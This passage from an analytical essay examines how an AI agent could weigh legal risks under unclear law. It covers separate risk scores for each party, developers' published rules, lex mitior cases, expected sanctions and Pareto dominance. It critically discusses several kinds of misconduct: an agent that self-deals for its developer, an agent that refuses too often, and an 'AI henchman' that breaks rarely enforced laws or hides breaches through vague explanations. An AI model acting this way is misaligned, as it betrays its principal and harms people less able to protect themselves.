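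The Appellate Body's reading was milder for a government that wanted to keep beef out, but it removed one ground for the United States and Canada, which wanted to sell beef, to challenge the ban. Treaties often work this way, since one state's obligation is usually another state's right. The International Court of Justice took account of this in 2009, in a dispute about Costa Rica's right to navigate a stretch of river that belongs to Nicaragua. It accepted that nobody should presume limits on a state's sovereignty, but held that this was no reason to start from a narrow reading of the treaty. It concluded that Costa Rica could carry passengers as well as goods.

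An agent that always chose the reading with the lightest duty for its principal would be applying *in dubio mitius* to a private company. If the duty is to keep customers' data safe, that reading leaves the customers with the most risk.

### Scoring a company's risk and its patients' risk separately

European data protection law already makes organisations record risks that fall on other people. Before a company processes personal data in a way likely to be risky, it must assess the danger to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned. *Identifying and Quantifying Trade-offs in Multi-Stakeholder Risk Evaluation* (Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2022) presents a software tool that helps with this assessment and gives each party its own risk score.

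They explain the problem with two security plans. Lower numbers mean less risk.

| Plan | Person whose data it is | Company in charge of the data | Contractor that handles the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Plan A is better for the contractor and Plan B for the company. Mollaeefar and Ranise call both plans Pareto optimal, meaning nobody's risk can fall without somebody else's rising. They leave the choice between such plans to a human decision-maker, who might consider cost or how easily the company can show it complied with the law.

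The main example is a health app from an Italian company. The tool scores how badly each of five threats would affect patients and the company. The patients' score combines the effects on health, freedom, social life and finances, with health counting most. The company's score combines the effects on reputation and finances, with finances counting more.

| Threat | Patients | Company |
|---|---|---|
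| Keeping data longer than necessary | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| Insiders altering or disclosing data | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Outsiders identifying patients in anonymised data | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| An attack that blocks the service | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No way for patients to correct or delete data | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Patients would lose most if they couldn't correct their data, and the company would lose most if outsiders identified its patients. The company can fully adopt, partly adopt or leave out each of 25 security measures, such as logging who opens a record. The tool calculates the remaining risk to each party for all 57,600 distinct combinations of results.

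One result was best for both parties, scoring 0.226 for patients and 0.417 for the company. The company could reach it with any of 360 sets of measures, so the example at first contained no conflict. Mollaeefar and Ranise then assumed that each party would accept a certain amount of risk in pursuit of its other aims. They considered only plans that left the patients' score at 0.45 or above and the company's at 0.55 or above. This produced six Pareto optimal plans.

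The conflict was probably missing at first because the tool treats security measures as free, so both parties would usually want more of them. Mollaeefar and Ranise acknowledge that extra copies of the data protect patients but can be expensive for the company and hard to manage. They leave the cost of measures to future work.

The tool's best plan is also strange, because it includes no measures against keeping data longer than necessary. Mollaeefar and Ranise attribute this to the low scores for that threat, and suggest that the company could raise them and run the tool again. But the formula is also a cause, because it weights each threat by its share of the remaining danger, so reducing a mild threat gives the serious ones a larger share. If the company kept the rest of the plan and took almost every measure against excessive storage, the patients' risk score would rise from about 0.23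 to about 0.49, although they would be safer. By following the best plan, the company would also break the EU rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary.

Separate scores for patients and the company show who gains from each plan. But each score already combines several kinds of loss, and combining them can introduce mistakes. Mollaeefar and Ranise concede that the scores and weights are quite subjective. They also assume that all parties agree on how likely each threat is. For a legal risk, that assumption is unlikely to hold if the parties disagree about what a court will decide.

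### Whether the developer's own exposure should count

The principal and third parties clearly belong in the loss profile, but whether the developer does is more contentious. Developers write the instructions that shape an agent's behaviour, so they can tell it to protect the developer. Two developers have published what they ask of their agents.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles that He and colleagues had tested. The new document is longer and is also called a constitution. Under it, Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight. For example, if Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

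OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, had three goals in the versions published during 2025: serving developers and users, preventing serious harm to users and others, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. It also barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an aim of their own. Both companies ask their models to consider liability and reputation, but not sales. Neither document specified how heavily to weigh harm to the company against a given harm to a user.

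There are good reasons to count the developer's exposure, because it is a real loss and the developer is as much a party to the case as the lender. Liability is also meant to influence how AI systems behave. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes AB 316, which she introduced, as a way to encourage the responsible development and use of AI. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to build a more careful agent, and telling the agent about the exposure is one way to do that.

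The developer may also be the only party that bears the combined cost of a mistake. If one lender's lawyer misreads a statute, the mistake affects that lender's customers, but a widely used model would repeat the mistake at every lender that relies on it. Each lender would see only a small risk, while people harmed at all of them might sue the developer.

The main objection is that an agent owes loyalty to its principal. Riedl and Desai give the example of a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the shopper might never learn of the cheaper offer. An agent that chose a reading of the law to protect its developer could do the same kind of harm. In the lending case, it would ignore the woman's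 age because that is always safe for the developer, leaving the lender liable if Reading 2 turned out to be correct.

Defenders of the developers' rules could answer that a secret deal with a seller is a way of making money, while avoiding a lawsuit is not, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI make this distinction. This answer is weaker when the agent protects the developer by shifting a loss to someone else. For instance, a refusal usually does the developer little harm, while the user goes without help that may have been lawful. An agent that counted the developer's legal risk but not the harm from refusing would refuse too often.

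Exposure is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose an agent deletes a family's photographs and restoring them costs €2,000. If the developer compensates the family in full, the developer bears €2,000 and the family bears nothing. An agent that recorded €2,000 for each would count the same loss twice. If the family has no claim, or never brings one, the family bears the €2,000 and the developer bears nothing, so an agent that looked only at exposure would record no loss.

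These objections are mostly about how much the developer's exposure should count and whether the principal knows about it. The loss profile should still include the exposure, since without it the agent couldn't tell Reading 1 from Reading 3. The exposure should be recorded separately from the harm to third parties, and the agent should tell the principal when it affects the agent's choice. For example, the agent could tell the lender that it proposes to ignore the applicant's age partly because the developer would be liable under Reading 3. The lender, which would be liable under Reading 2, could then get its own legal advice before the agent acts.

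## Comparing sanctions and the chance of enforcement

In the lending case, the lender may be liable whether or not the agent uses the applicant's age. The sanction could be anything from a warning letter to closure, so to compare the two risks, the agent also needs to know how severe each sanction is and how likely the lender is to face it.

### Sanctions of different kinds

Suppose a lender that breaks the ban on using age pays a fine of €50,000, while a lender that overlooks a foreseeable fall in income loses the right to collect the loan. If the woman borrows €30,000 and soon stops paying, the second breach costs the lender nearly €30,000. The agent can compare the two losses because both are sums of money, and the fine is larger.

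The comparison is harder if the penalty for the second breach is a one-month suspension of the lender's licence. The lender could estimate a month's lost profit, but some customers would never return, and nobody knows how many. If the penalty were six months in prison for the manager who approved the scoring system, an estimate of lost profit wouldn't help at all, because the manager would bear the loss and it wouldn't be financial.

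Legislatures choose a sanction for each breach, but they seldom set an exchange rate between different kinds of sanction. Section 43 of Germany's Criminal Code is a partial exception. German courts set fines in daily units based on the offender's income, and an offender who can't pay serves one day in prison for every two units. Until 2024, the rate was one day per unit. Authorities use this rate to deal with unpaid fines, but a company can't use it to decide whether to risk a fine or the loss of its licence. Nor does the rate measure how severe prison is compared with a fine, since the legislature halved the prison time without claiming that a day in prison had become twice as bad.

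The severity of a sanction also depends on who receives it. A €50,000 fine might close a small lender but barely affect a large bank. The agent should therefore record each sanction in its own terms, such as "licence suspended for a month", and add a monetary estimate only where somebody has a basis for one.

### The milder of two criminal laws

Criminal courts have long experience of ranking sanctions. When the law changes between an offence and the final judgment, courts in many countries must apply the version that is milder for the accused, a rule known as *lex mitior* (Latin for "the milder law"). *Applicability of the principle of the retroactivity of the more lenient criminal law* (2023), a research note from the Court of Justice of the European Union, examined thirteen member states and found the rule in all except Ireland.

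A cautious agent makes nearly the same comparison as these courts, but it is looking for the heaviest penalty in order to avoid it, rather than the lightest in order to impose it.

Two penalties are easy to rank when one law prescribes four years in prison and the other prescribes six, but most criminal laws set a range. Suppose an old code punishes an offence with 2 to 15 years in prison and a new code with 5 to 10.

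| | Old code | New code | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest sentence | 2 years | 5 years | Old code |
| Heaviest sentence | 15 years | 10 years | New code |

A court that compares the codes in the abstract must decide from their texts alone whether the minimum or the maximum sentence matters more, and the texts don't settle this. A court that compares them on the facts asks what sentence this defendant would face under each. The old code is milder for a first offender who played a small part and would get the minimum, which is 2 years under the old code and 5 under the new one. It is harsher for a ringleader who would get the maximum, which is 15 years under the old code and 10 under the new one. Greece's criminal code requires this second kind of comparison, because courts must apply the law most favourable to the accused "in each specific case".

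German courts don't let the defendant combine the two-year minimum with the ten-year maximum. They must apply one law as a whole, because no legislature passed a law with a range of 2 to 10 years.

### Thirty years, life and the death penalty

The European Court of Human Rights recognised lex mitior as a human right in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009). In September 1999, Scoppola killed his wife and injured one of his sons. Because he had committed several offences, he faced life imprisonment with daytime isolation. In January 2000, a new Italian law allowed defendants facing life to receive thirty years instead if they accepted a summary trial, which a judge decides in private, largely on the prosecution's file. Scoppola accepted, and a judge in Rome gave him thirty years on November 24, 2000. That same day, the government issued a decree under which defendants like him would get life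 without isolation instead. An appeal court applied the decree and sentenced him to life.

The European Court held that Italy owed Scoppola the mildest of all the laws in force between the crime and the final judgment, which was the one offering thirty years. To do so, it had to depart from a 1978 decision that the European Convention on Human Rights gave no such right. The court ranked the sentences by length alone, which was simple because each law led to exactly one sentence and thirty years is less than life. Scoppola was born in 1940 and would have been nearly ninety at the end of a full thirty-year term, so the two sentences may have differed less in practice than they seem to.

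*Maktouf and Damjanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2013) was a harder case. A Bosnian court had convicted both men of war crimes from the 1990s under Bosnia's 2003 criminal code rather than the 1976 Yugoslav code, which was in force when they committed the crimes.

| Penalty for war crimes | 1976 code | 2003 code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 5 to 15 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Gravest cases | Death, or 20 years instead | 20 to 45 years |
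| Lowest sentence for an accomplice | 1 year | 5 years |

Bosnia's government argued that the 2003 code was milder because it had no death penalty. The European Court answered that neither man was responsible for anyone's death, so neither had faced execution. Maktouf had helped to abduct two civilians and received five years, the least that the 2003 code allowed for an accomplice. Damjanović had beaten prisoners and received eleven years, one more than the minimum. Since both sentences were near the bottom of the range, the minimum sentence mattered most, and it was lower under the 1976 code.

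Both sentences would also have been lawful under the 1976 code, so nobody could show that the men would have received less under it. The court still held unanimously that Bosnia had violated their rights, because a lower sentence was possible. It declined to decide in the abstract whether Bosnia could apply the 2003 code to war crimes. By its reasoning, the 2003 code could be the more lenient one for a commander convicted of a massacre, because the 1976 code allowed the death penalty.

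The European Court could settle this case because it knew that both sentences lay near the minimum. An agent comparing two readings before it acts doesn't have that information. It would have to predict whether a regulator would treat its principal as a careless first offender or a persistent one, and that might determine which reading carries the heavier sanction. It should therefore record the lightest, heaviest and expected sanction under each reading.

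Even when judges agree on which sentence is lighter, they can disagree about whether it belongs in the comparison if the defendant could have had it only by choosing differently. In *Cesarano v. Italy* (2024), while the defendant was on trial for murders committed in 1983, Italy briefly offered thirty years to defendants who chose a summary trial. He didn't ask for one until 2012, long after the offer had ended, and received life without isolation. The majority found no violation because he had never made the choice that would have made the thirty-year sentence available to him. Judge Felici dissented because *Scoppola* entitled defendants to the mildest of all the laws in force between the crime and the final judgment.

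An agent faces the same difficulty if a regulator halves fines for companies that report their own breaches. The agent has to decide whether to record the full fine or half of it before its principal has decided whether it would report a breach.

### Competing readings and competing laws

Lex mitior applies when one law replaces another. It is less clear that it extends to competing readings of a single law. Italy tried to use this distinction in *Scoppola*, arguing that its decree merely clarified what the earlier law had always meant. The European Court replied that the earlier law had not been particularly ambiguous and that Italy had cited no conflicting decisions about it.

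The question came up in a case about Slovenia's 2008 criminal code, which capped the combined sentence for several offences at twenty years, even though a single offence could carry thirty. Slovenian courts sentenced a murderer who had also committed lesser offences to thirty years in total. The European Court's majority held that he should have had the benefit of the more lenient rule. In a dissent published by the legal research service Lexploria, Judge Sajó argued that there was no later, milder law to apply and that the Slovenian courts had adopted one reasonable interpretation of the law in force.

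His objection limits what an agent can take from these cases. They show how to tell which of two penalties is lighter, but they don't establish that a court must choose the lighter reading of an unclear law. In *Scoppola*, the European Court also restated a separate principle that does apply to readings, which is that courts must not stretch a criminal law against the accused, for instance by analogy. This makes a very broad reading of a criminal statute less likely to succeed in court, and the agent can account for that when estimating the chance that each reading is correct.

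Courts also simplify the comparison by leaving some rules out. The European Court treats the rules on early release as part of carrying out a sentence, not as part of the penalty. Under this approach, ten years with release after five is heavier than eight years served in full. The Court also treats limitation periods, the deadlines for prosecuting an offence, as procedure. In *Previti v Italy* (2013), Italy had changed these periods while Previti was being prosecuted, but excluded cases that had already reached its highest criminal court, including his. Lex mitior did not help him because it doesn't cover procedural rules. So the comparison includes a new law that takes one year off a sentence but leaves out a new deadline that would end the prosecution altogether.

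These courts can rank penalties by severity alone because the accused is already in court. An agent deciding whether to act doesn't know whether there will ever be a case.

### Probability times size

The economist Gary Becker combined severity with likelihood in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that people who consider breaking the law compare what they would gain with the punishment they expect. The expected sanction is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size:

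expected sanction = *p* × *f*

A 10% chance of a €100,000 fine and a 50% chance of a €20,000 fine both give an expected sanction of €10,000. Becker showed that a government could therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more heavily.

The two fines are equivalent only for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result. A risk-averse person would pay more than the average loss to avoid the chance of a very large one. Becker concluded that raising the fine deters risk-averse people more than raising its probability by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk.

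Suppose a shop uses an agent to write labels for a herbal tea that may cause drowsiness. On one reading of the labelling law, the label must warn about this. On another, the warning is a medical claim, which the law forbids for tea. The agent estimates a 10% chance of a €100,000 fine for omitting the warning and a 60% chance of a €20,000 fine for including it.

Consider a large chain, and an owner whose whole wealth is €120,000. One common way to represent the owner's caution is to value wealth by its square root, so that each further euro lost hurts more than the one before. With wealth *W*, the value of facing a fine is:

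*p* × √(*W* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × √*W*

Leaving the warning out gives 0.1 × √20,000 + 0.9 × √120,000, or about 325.9. Having €106,200 for certain would give the owner the same value, so the risk is as bad as a certain loss of about €13,800.

| | Leave the warning out | Put the warning in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fine | 10% | 60% |
| Size of the fine | €100,000 | €20,000 |
| Expected sanction | €10,000 | €12,000 |
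| Equivalent certain loss for the small owner | About €13,800 | About €12,200 |

The chain can absorb either fine, so it should compare the expected sanctions and leave the warning out. The small owner should include it, because a large loss would hurt them more. Neither is making a mistake, even though they face the same law, fines and chances of enforcement. The labelling law doesn't determine how much a loss would hurt each of them. Many companies use scoring grids that multiply a likelihood score by a severity score, and these grids would lead every company to leave the warning out.

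The table covers only the shop's exposure, so any harm to the people who drink the tea needs its own entry in the loss profile.

### Whether the chance of enforcement should count

The 10% in the tea example is the product of two chances. It could be, for example, a 20% chance that a court adopts the reading that makes the act illegal, multiplied by a 50% chance, given that reading, that somebody notices the breach and acts on it. Becker's formula gives the same result if the reading is certain to be correct and the regulator catches one shop in ten.

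Most people would accept that an agent facing unsettled law should consider the first chance, since it concerns whether the act is legal. Considering the second is controversial because it concerns whether the principal will get away with an illegal act.

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, told law students that to know only the law, they should look at it from the viewpoint of a bad man, who "cares only for the material consequences". Holmes thought that a legal duty was simply a prediction that a court would make someone suffer for doing or omitting certain things. He meant to separate law from morality, not to recommend living like the bad man. On this view, a duty that courts will never enforce is hard to tell from no duty at all.

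O'Keefe and colleagues compare the bad man to an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it is expected to harm its principal more than benefit them. They add that, on an interpretation proposed by the legal philosopher David Luban, the henchman is worse than the bad man. Luban distinguishes the bad man, who breaks a contract and accepts the result, from a "very bad man" who then refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect.

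Their alternative comes from another legal philosopher, H.L.A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" on law. People who take it treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising other people's. They stop at a red light on an empty road because the light is red, whether or not there is a camera. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could really hold such an attitude, but argue that developers can build an agent that behaves as if it did. An agent that gave less weight to rarely enforced duties would avoid punishment without following the law. An agent that behaved as if it held the internal point of view would give the same weight to a duty that regulators enforce every day and one that they enforce once in ten years.

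Writers on perfect enforcement, meaning the detection or prevention of every breach, reply that people other than the bad man also break rules knowingly. Kent Greenawalt (1985), whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, observed that officials often adopt rules that neither drafters nor enforcers expect to be fully enforced, because broad rules are easier to write and administer. Tim Wu's *Tolerated Use* (2008) describes how copyright owners knowingly tolerate much infringement, sometimes because it gives them free publicity, as a fan's drawing of a film character can. O'Keefe and colleagues report from their workshop that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. On this view, low enforcement is evidence of how a community has decided to live with a rule, and an agent that ignores this evidence holds its principal to a stricter standard than other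 people follow.

Defenders of strict compliance can point out that the legal system has ways to retire a rule. Legislatures repeal statutes, regulators publish policies on what they won't pursue, and Scottish courts can treat a statute from before the 1707 union with England as lapsed through long disuse. If none of this has happened, the rule is still in force. The person who tolerates a violation also decides how far that tolerance extends. A film studio that ignores one fan's drawing hasn't licensed a company's agents to sell a million of them, and may object if they do.

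Scale works against strict agents as well, which was the workshop's concern about automated enforcement of data protection law.

### A case where the two views disagree

The lending case shows how much the chance of enforcement matters. Suppose the lender has no underwriters, so the agent must either use the woman's age and breach Reading 1 or ignore it and breach Reading 2. The readings are equally likely to be correct, and this time both breaches lead to fines. The fine for using age is €50,000, but applicants rarely learn why a lender refused them, so a regulator acts on only one breach in a hundred. The fine for ignoring a fall in income is €10,000, and the regulator checks loan files often enough to catch half the breaches.

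| | Use her age | Ignore her age |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent would breach | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
| Chance that this reading is correct | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a fine if it is | 1% | 50% |
| Fine | €50,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected fine, counting enforcement | €250 | €2,500 |
| Expected fine if every breach led to one | €25,000 | €5,000 |

An agent that counts the chance of enforcement uses the woman's age, because the expected fine is a tenth of what it is for ignoring it. It treats Reading 2, which requires the use of age, as the cautious reading. An agent that leaves out the chance of enforcement ignores her age, because the expected fine for ignoring it is then a fifth as large, and treats Reading 1 as the cautious reading. The agents agree about what the statute might mean, how likely each reading is and how large the fines are. An instruction to be cautious doesn't tell them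 whether to count the chance of enforcement.

Becker's argument raises a difficulty for the last row, even though that row may look like the law-abiding answer. Legislators may have set a fine of €50,000 because they knew that lenders who discriminate seldom get caught. If so, the fine already makes up for the low chance of enforcement, and an agent that counts the large fine but ignores the small chance exaggerates how serious the legislature thought the breach was. Legislators also set fines in other ways, such as copying the figure from an earlier statute, so an agent usually can't tell whether a fine was raised to make up for weak enforcement. Someone who takes Hart's internal point of view might say that the size of a fine is a poor guide to how much a duty matters anyway. The agent would then need some other way to choose between two duties that are equally likely to be real.

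The argument from tolerated breach depends on why enforcement is rare. Film studios know about fan drawings and mostly don't mind, but the lender's applicants would mind a great deal if they knew that it had used their age. The chance of enforcement against the lender is 1% because the applicants can't see the breach, and nothing suggests that the regulator or the public has accepted it. An agent that treated this low chance as a reason to allow the breach would take less care with people who are less able to protect themselves.

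Such an agent would also have a reason to give the woman a vague explanation for a refusal, because a complaint would then be less likely and the expected fine would fall. By the arithmetic in the table, hiding a breach can be as "cautious" as avoiding one. With fan drawings, the agent would gain little by hiding them, since the studio's tolerance doesn't depend on not knowing about them.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for agents that judge legality by predicting what a court would decide. The agent should not count its ability to bribe a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade a president to issue a pardon, because these might change who wins the case but not whether the act was legal. They compare this to US federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret that state's law. A federal judge may base that prediction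 on the state court's past decisions, but not on how easy it would be to bribe one of its justices.

The agent can apply this limit by recording the chance that a reading is correct separately from the chance that anyone enforces it. It can then use the chance of correctness for every reading, but would use the chance of enforcement only where the people the rule protects, or the officials who enforce it, know about such breaches and have chosen to let them pass.

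The first chance can also be hard to state. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. If the agent predicts what courts will actually do, every reading of these rules gets a chance close to zero, including the correct one. The agent would have to ask what a court would decide if the question reached it, and there may be no past decisions to help it answer.

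## Testing whether one reading is safer on every count

Once the agent has a loss profile for each act, it can compare some acts without deciding whose losses matter most. One act dominates another if it is no worse on any entry and better on at least one. If each act is better on some entry, the two are incomparable.

### Why dominance is a partial order

Number the entries of the profile from 1 to *d*, and write *aᵢ* for the loss that act A brings on entry *i*. Act A dominates act B when:

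*aᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* for every entry *i*, and *aᵢ* < *bᵢ* for at least one.

Emmerich and Deutz (2024) give this definition in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a set of lecture notes for computer science students. They call the relation Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An act is undominated when no available act dominates it.

Dominance is a partial order, meaning it ranks acts consistently but may leave some pairs unranked. No act dominates itself, because no loss is smaller than itself. Dominance is also transitive. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then *aᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ* on every entry, so A is never worse than C. On at least one entry *aᵢ* < *bᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ*, so A is better than C there and therefore dominates it.

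It follows that two acts can't dominate each other. If A dominated B and B dominated A, then A would dominate itself. Finally, some pairs have no ranking, like the books and the dumbbell in the parcel example.

Different acts can also have identical profiles, as when a lender can refer a case to either of two equally good underwriters. These acts are tied rather than incomparable, because swapping one for the other changes nobody's losses. Swapping between incomparable acts makes at least one entry in the profile worse and at least one better.

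### The lending example in figures

Return to the lender that has no underwriters. Its agent must use the 61-year-old applicant's age, which Reading 2 requires, or ignore it, as Readings 1 and 3 require. The agent thinks that Readings 1 and 2 each have a 40% chance of being correct and Reading 3 a 20% chance. This time the possible losses are as follows:

- If the agent uses her age and Reading 1 or Reading 3 is correct, there is a 5% chance of a $200,000 fine. The lender pays it under Reading 1 and the developer under Reading 3.
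- If the agent ignores her age and Reading 2 is correct, there is a 50% chance that the lender pays a $20,000 penalty. There is also a 20% chance that the woman, who now has a loan she can't afford, loses $30,000.

To keep the example small, count no other losses. Multiplying the chances by the amounts gives these expected losses:

| Bearer | Use her age | Ignore her age |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | 0.4 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $4,000 | 0.4 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $4,000 |
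| Developer | 0.2 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $2,000 | $0 |
| Borrower | $0 | 0.4 × 0.2 × $30,000 = $2,400 |

Using her age gives an expected loss of $4,000 for the lender, $2,000 for the developer and zero for the borrower. Ignoring it leaves the lender's expected loss at $4,000, lowers the developer's to zero and raises the borrower's to $2,400, so neither act dominates the other. An agent told to follow the safer reading can't choose between Reading 1 and Reading 2 from these figures.

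If the lender hired an underwriter, referral would have the profile (0, 0, 0) and would dominate both acts. It would still dominate them if the lender counted the cost of the underwriter's time, as long as that was no more than $4,000 per application. Above $4,000, referral would be worse for the lender and better for the others, so it would no longer dominate either act.

Neither of the two remaining acts dominates the other, and this doesn't depend much on the agent's estimates of which reading a court would adopt. Whatever the chances of the three readings, using the borrower's age creates no risk for her, and ignoring it creates no risk for the developer. As long as the agent gives Readings 2 and 3 some chance of being correct, each act is therefore better for one of these two parties.

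An agent that left out the chance of enforcement would reach the same result. If every breach led to a penalty, the lender's expected loss would be $80,000 for using her age and $8,000 for ignoring it. The developer's would be $40,000 for using it and nothing for ignoring it. Ignoring her age would look much better for both companies, but the borrower would still be worse off.

### A diagram of the ranking

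Emmerich and Deutz draw rankings like this one as Hasse diagrams. Each option is a point. Here the safer options go lower, and a line joins two options when one dominates the other and no third option comes between them.

For the lender with an underwriter, "refer" goes at the bottom. "Use her age" and "ignore her age" go side by side above it, with a line from "refer" to each. No line joins the upper two, so the diagram is V-shaped.

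Suppose the agent could also use her age but send the decision late, which would add $1,000 to the lender's expected loss. This act has the profile (5, 2, 0), so it goes above "use her age", and a line joins them. It needs no separate line to "refer", because the path down through "use her age" already connects them. But no downward path leads from the late decision to "ignore her age", so those two acts are incomparable, even though nobody would choose to send the decision late when the agent could use her age on time.

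The diagram for a speed limit or a deadline would be a single vertical line, with the safest option at the bottom. If the lender loses its underwriter, the lowest point of the V disappears. Using her age and ignoring it are then both undominated, although neither has become any safer.

### How leaving someone out creates a ranking

The two acts are incomparable only because the agent counts all three parties. Here are the results if it counts fewer, again in thousands of dollars.

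| Losses the agent counts | Use her age | Ignore her age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Lender and developer | (4, 2) | (4, 0) | Ignoring her age dominates |
| Lender and borrower | (4, 0) | (4, 2.4) | Using her age dominates |
| Lender, developer and borrower | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 0, 2.4) | Incomparable |

An agent that forgot the borrower would report that ignoring her age was safer on every count, and one that forgot the developer would report the opposite, though each report would be correct for the entries it included.

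Adding an entry to a loss profile can break a ranking, but as Emmerich and Deutz point out, if each of two options is already better on some entry, no extra entry can change that. In their example, a buyer compares cars by price and top speed, and a BMW dominates a Lincoln limousine because it is cheaper and faster. If the buyer also wants a long car, the BMW no longer dominates, because the Lincoln is longer. A complete loss profile can therefore leave more pairs unranked than one with missing entries, and an agent that nearly always finds a safest act may be leaving out some of the people affected.

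The test also doesn't depend on how large each difference is. If the borrower's expected loss were one cent instead of $2,400, the two acts would still be incomparable. Almost everyone would then rightly find the choice easy and say that the agent should ignore her age, but they would still be judging that one cent for her matters less than $2,000 for the developer. Adding the entries together would build in the same judgement, because it gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it.

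### Equal averages and unequal risks

The lender's two entries are equal on average, but using the woman's age gives the lender a 2% chance of losing $200,000 (40% × 5%), while ignoring it gives a 20% chance of losing $20,000 (40% × 50%). A risk-neutral lender would be indifferent between them. Any risk-averse lender would prefer the smaller, more likely penalty, and the agent can show this without knowing how risk-averse the lender is.

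Ignoring her age gives the lender a 20% chance of a $20,000 penalty. Suppose that whenever the penalty falls due, the regulator offers the lender a gamble instead, with a 10% chance of paying $200,000 and a 90% chance of paying nothing. The gamble costs $20,000 on average, the same as the penalty. A lender that always accepted would have a 2% chance (20% × 10%) of paying $200,000, which is the same risk it takes by using her age.

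Economists call this kind of change a mean-preserving spread, because it spreads out the possible results and leaves the average unchanged. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) defines a strongly risk-averse person as one who never prefers the spread-out version. According to the paper, a mean-preserving spread never has a smaller variance (the usual statistical measure of how far results scatter) than the original risk, but a risk with the same average and a larger variance isn't always a mean-preserving spread. The agent therefore can't rank two such risks by variance alone.

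The general test is second-order stochastic dominance. A utility function assigns a value to each level of wealth, as the square root did for the owner of the tea shop. According to Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, prospect X dominates prospect Y in this sense when, for every utility function *u* that is increasing and concave:

E[*u*(X)] ≥ E[*u*(Y)]

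E stands for the average over all possible results. "Increasing" means that more money is never worse, and "concave" means that an extra dollar is never worth more to a rich person than to the same person when poorer. If the lender has wealth *W*, in thousands of dollars, ignoring her age passes the test when:

0.2 × *u*(*W* − 20) + 0.8 × *u*(*W*) ≥ 0.02 × *u*(*W* − 200) + 0.98 × *u*(*W*)

Subtracting 0.8 × *u*(*W*) from both sides and dividing by 0.2 leaves:

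*u*(*W* − 20) ≥ 0.1 × *u*(*W* − 200) + 0.9 × *u*(*W*)

The right side is the average value of the regulator's gamble, and the left side is the value of paying its average cost for certain. The left side is at least as large as the right for every concave function, not just the square root.

Insurers use the same comparison for losses and call it stop-loss order. Suppose the lender buys a policy that pays whatever it loses above the first $10,000. The expected payout is $3,800 (2% × $190,000) if the agent uses the woman's age and $2,000 (20% × $10,000) if the agent ignores it. The expected payout is higher if the agent uses her age for any threshold between zero and $200,000.

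This ranking of the lender's risks depends more on the estimates than the earlier result did. If the agent raised the chance of Reading 2 from 40% to 45% and lowered the chance of Reading 3 to 15%, ignoring her age would cost the lender $4,500 on average, against $4,000 for using it. A mildly risk-averse lender might then use her age to get the lower average loss, while a very risk-averse one might ignore it to get the smaller maximum loss, so neither risk would dominate the other.

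On the original figures, ignoring the borrower's age is now better for a risk-averse lender as well as for the developer. The two acts are still incomparable, because ignoring her age gives her an 8% chance of losing $30,000 and using it gives her none. The lender's attitude to risk doesn't determine how much her loss should count.

There is also no standard test that compares all three parties' risks in one step. *Multivariate Majorization in Principal-Agents Models* (2023) reports that the literature had no definition of second-order stochastic dominance for several quantities at once, and proposes one. An agent can test each party's entry separately instead, but those tests don't show which losses happen together. If the agent ignores the woman's age and Reading 2 is correct, she and the lender may both lose money on the same loan. If it uses her age, the lender and the developer can't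 both be fined for the same decision, because Readings 1 and 3 can't both be correct.

### How often one profile dominates another

An agent might hope to find a dominant act fairly often when profiles have two entries, but this is much less likely when profiles are long. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that one of two randomly chosen options dominates the other, assuming that the comparisons on different entries are independent and that no two entries are equal.

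On each entry, act A has a 1 in 2 chance of being the better one. The chance that A is better on all *d* entries is therefore (1/2)*ᵈ*. The chance that B is better on all of them is the same, so the chance that one act dominates the other is:

2 × (1/2)*ᵈ* = 2^(1 − *d*)

| Number of independent entries | Chance that one act dominates the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 |
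| 6 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 |

The problem remains even when there are many options. Allmendinger and colleagues also generated 30 random artificial problems for each number of objectives, all with 1,024 possible solutions. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. An agent facing such a problem with twenty objectives could rule out almost none of the options by dominance.

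Legal losses are rarely independent, however. A fine, a compensation claim, lawyers' fees and bad publicity usually follow from the same finding that a company broke the law, so an act that is worse for the lender on one of these entries will probably be worse on the others. Allmendinger and colleagues note that this positive correlation makes dominance more likely. In the extreme case, suppose a profile's six entries form three pairs, and the act that is better on one entry in a pair is always better on the other. The chance of dominance is then 1 in 4, as with three independent entries, instead of 1 in 32.

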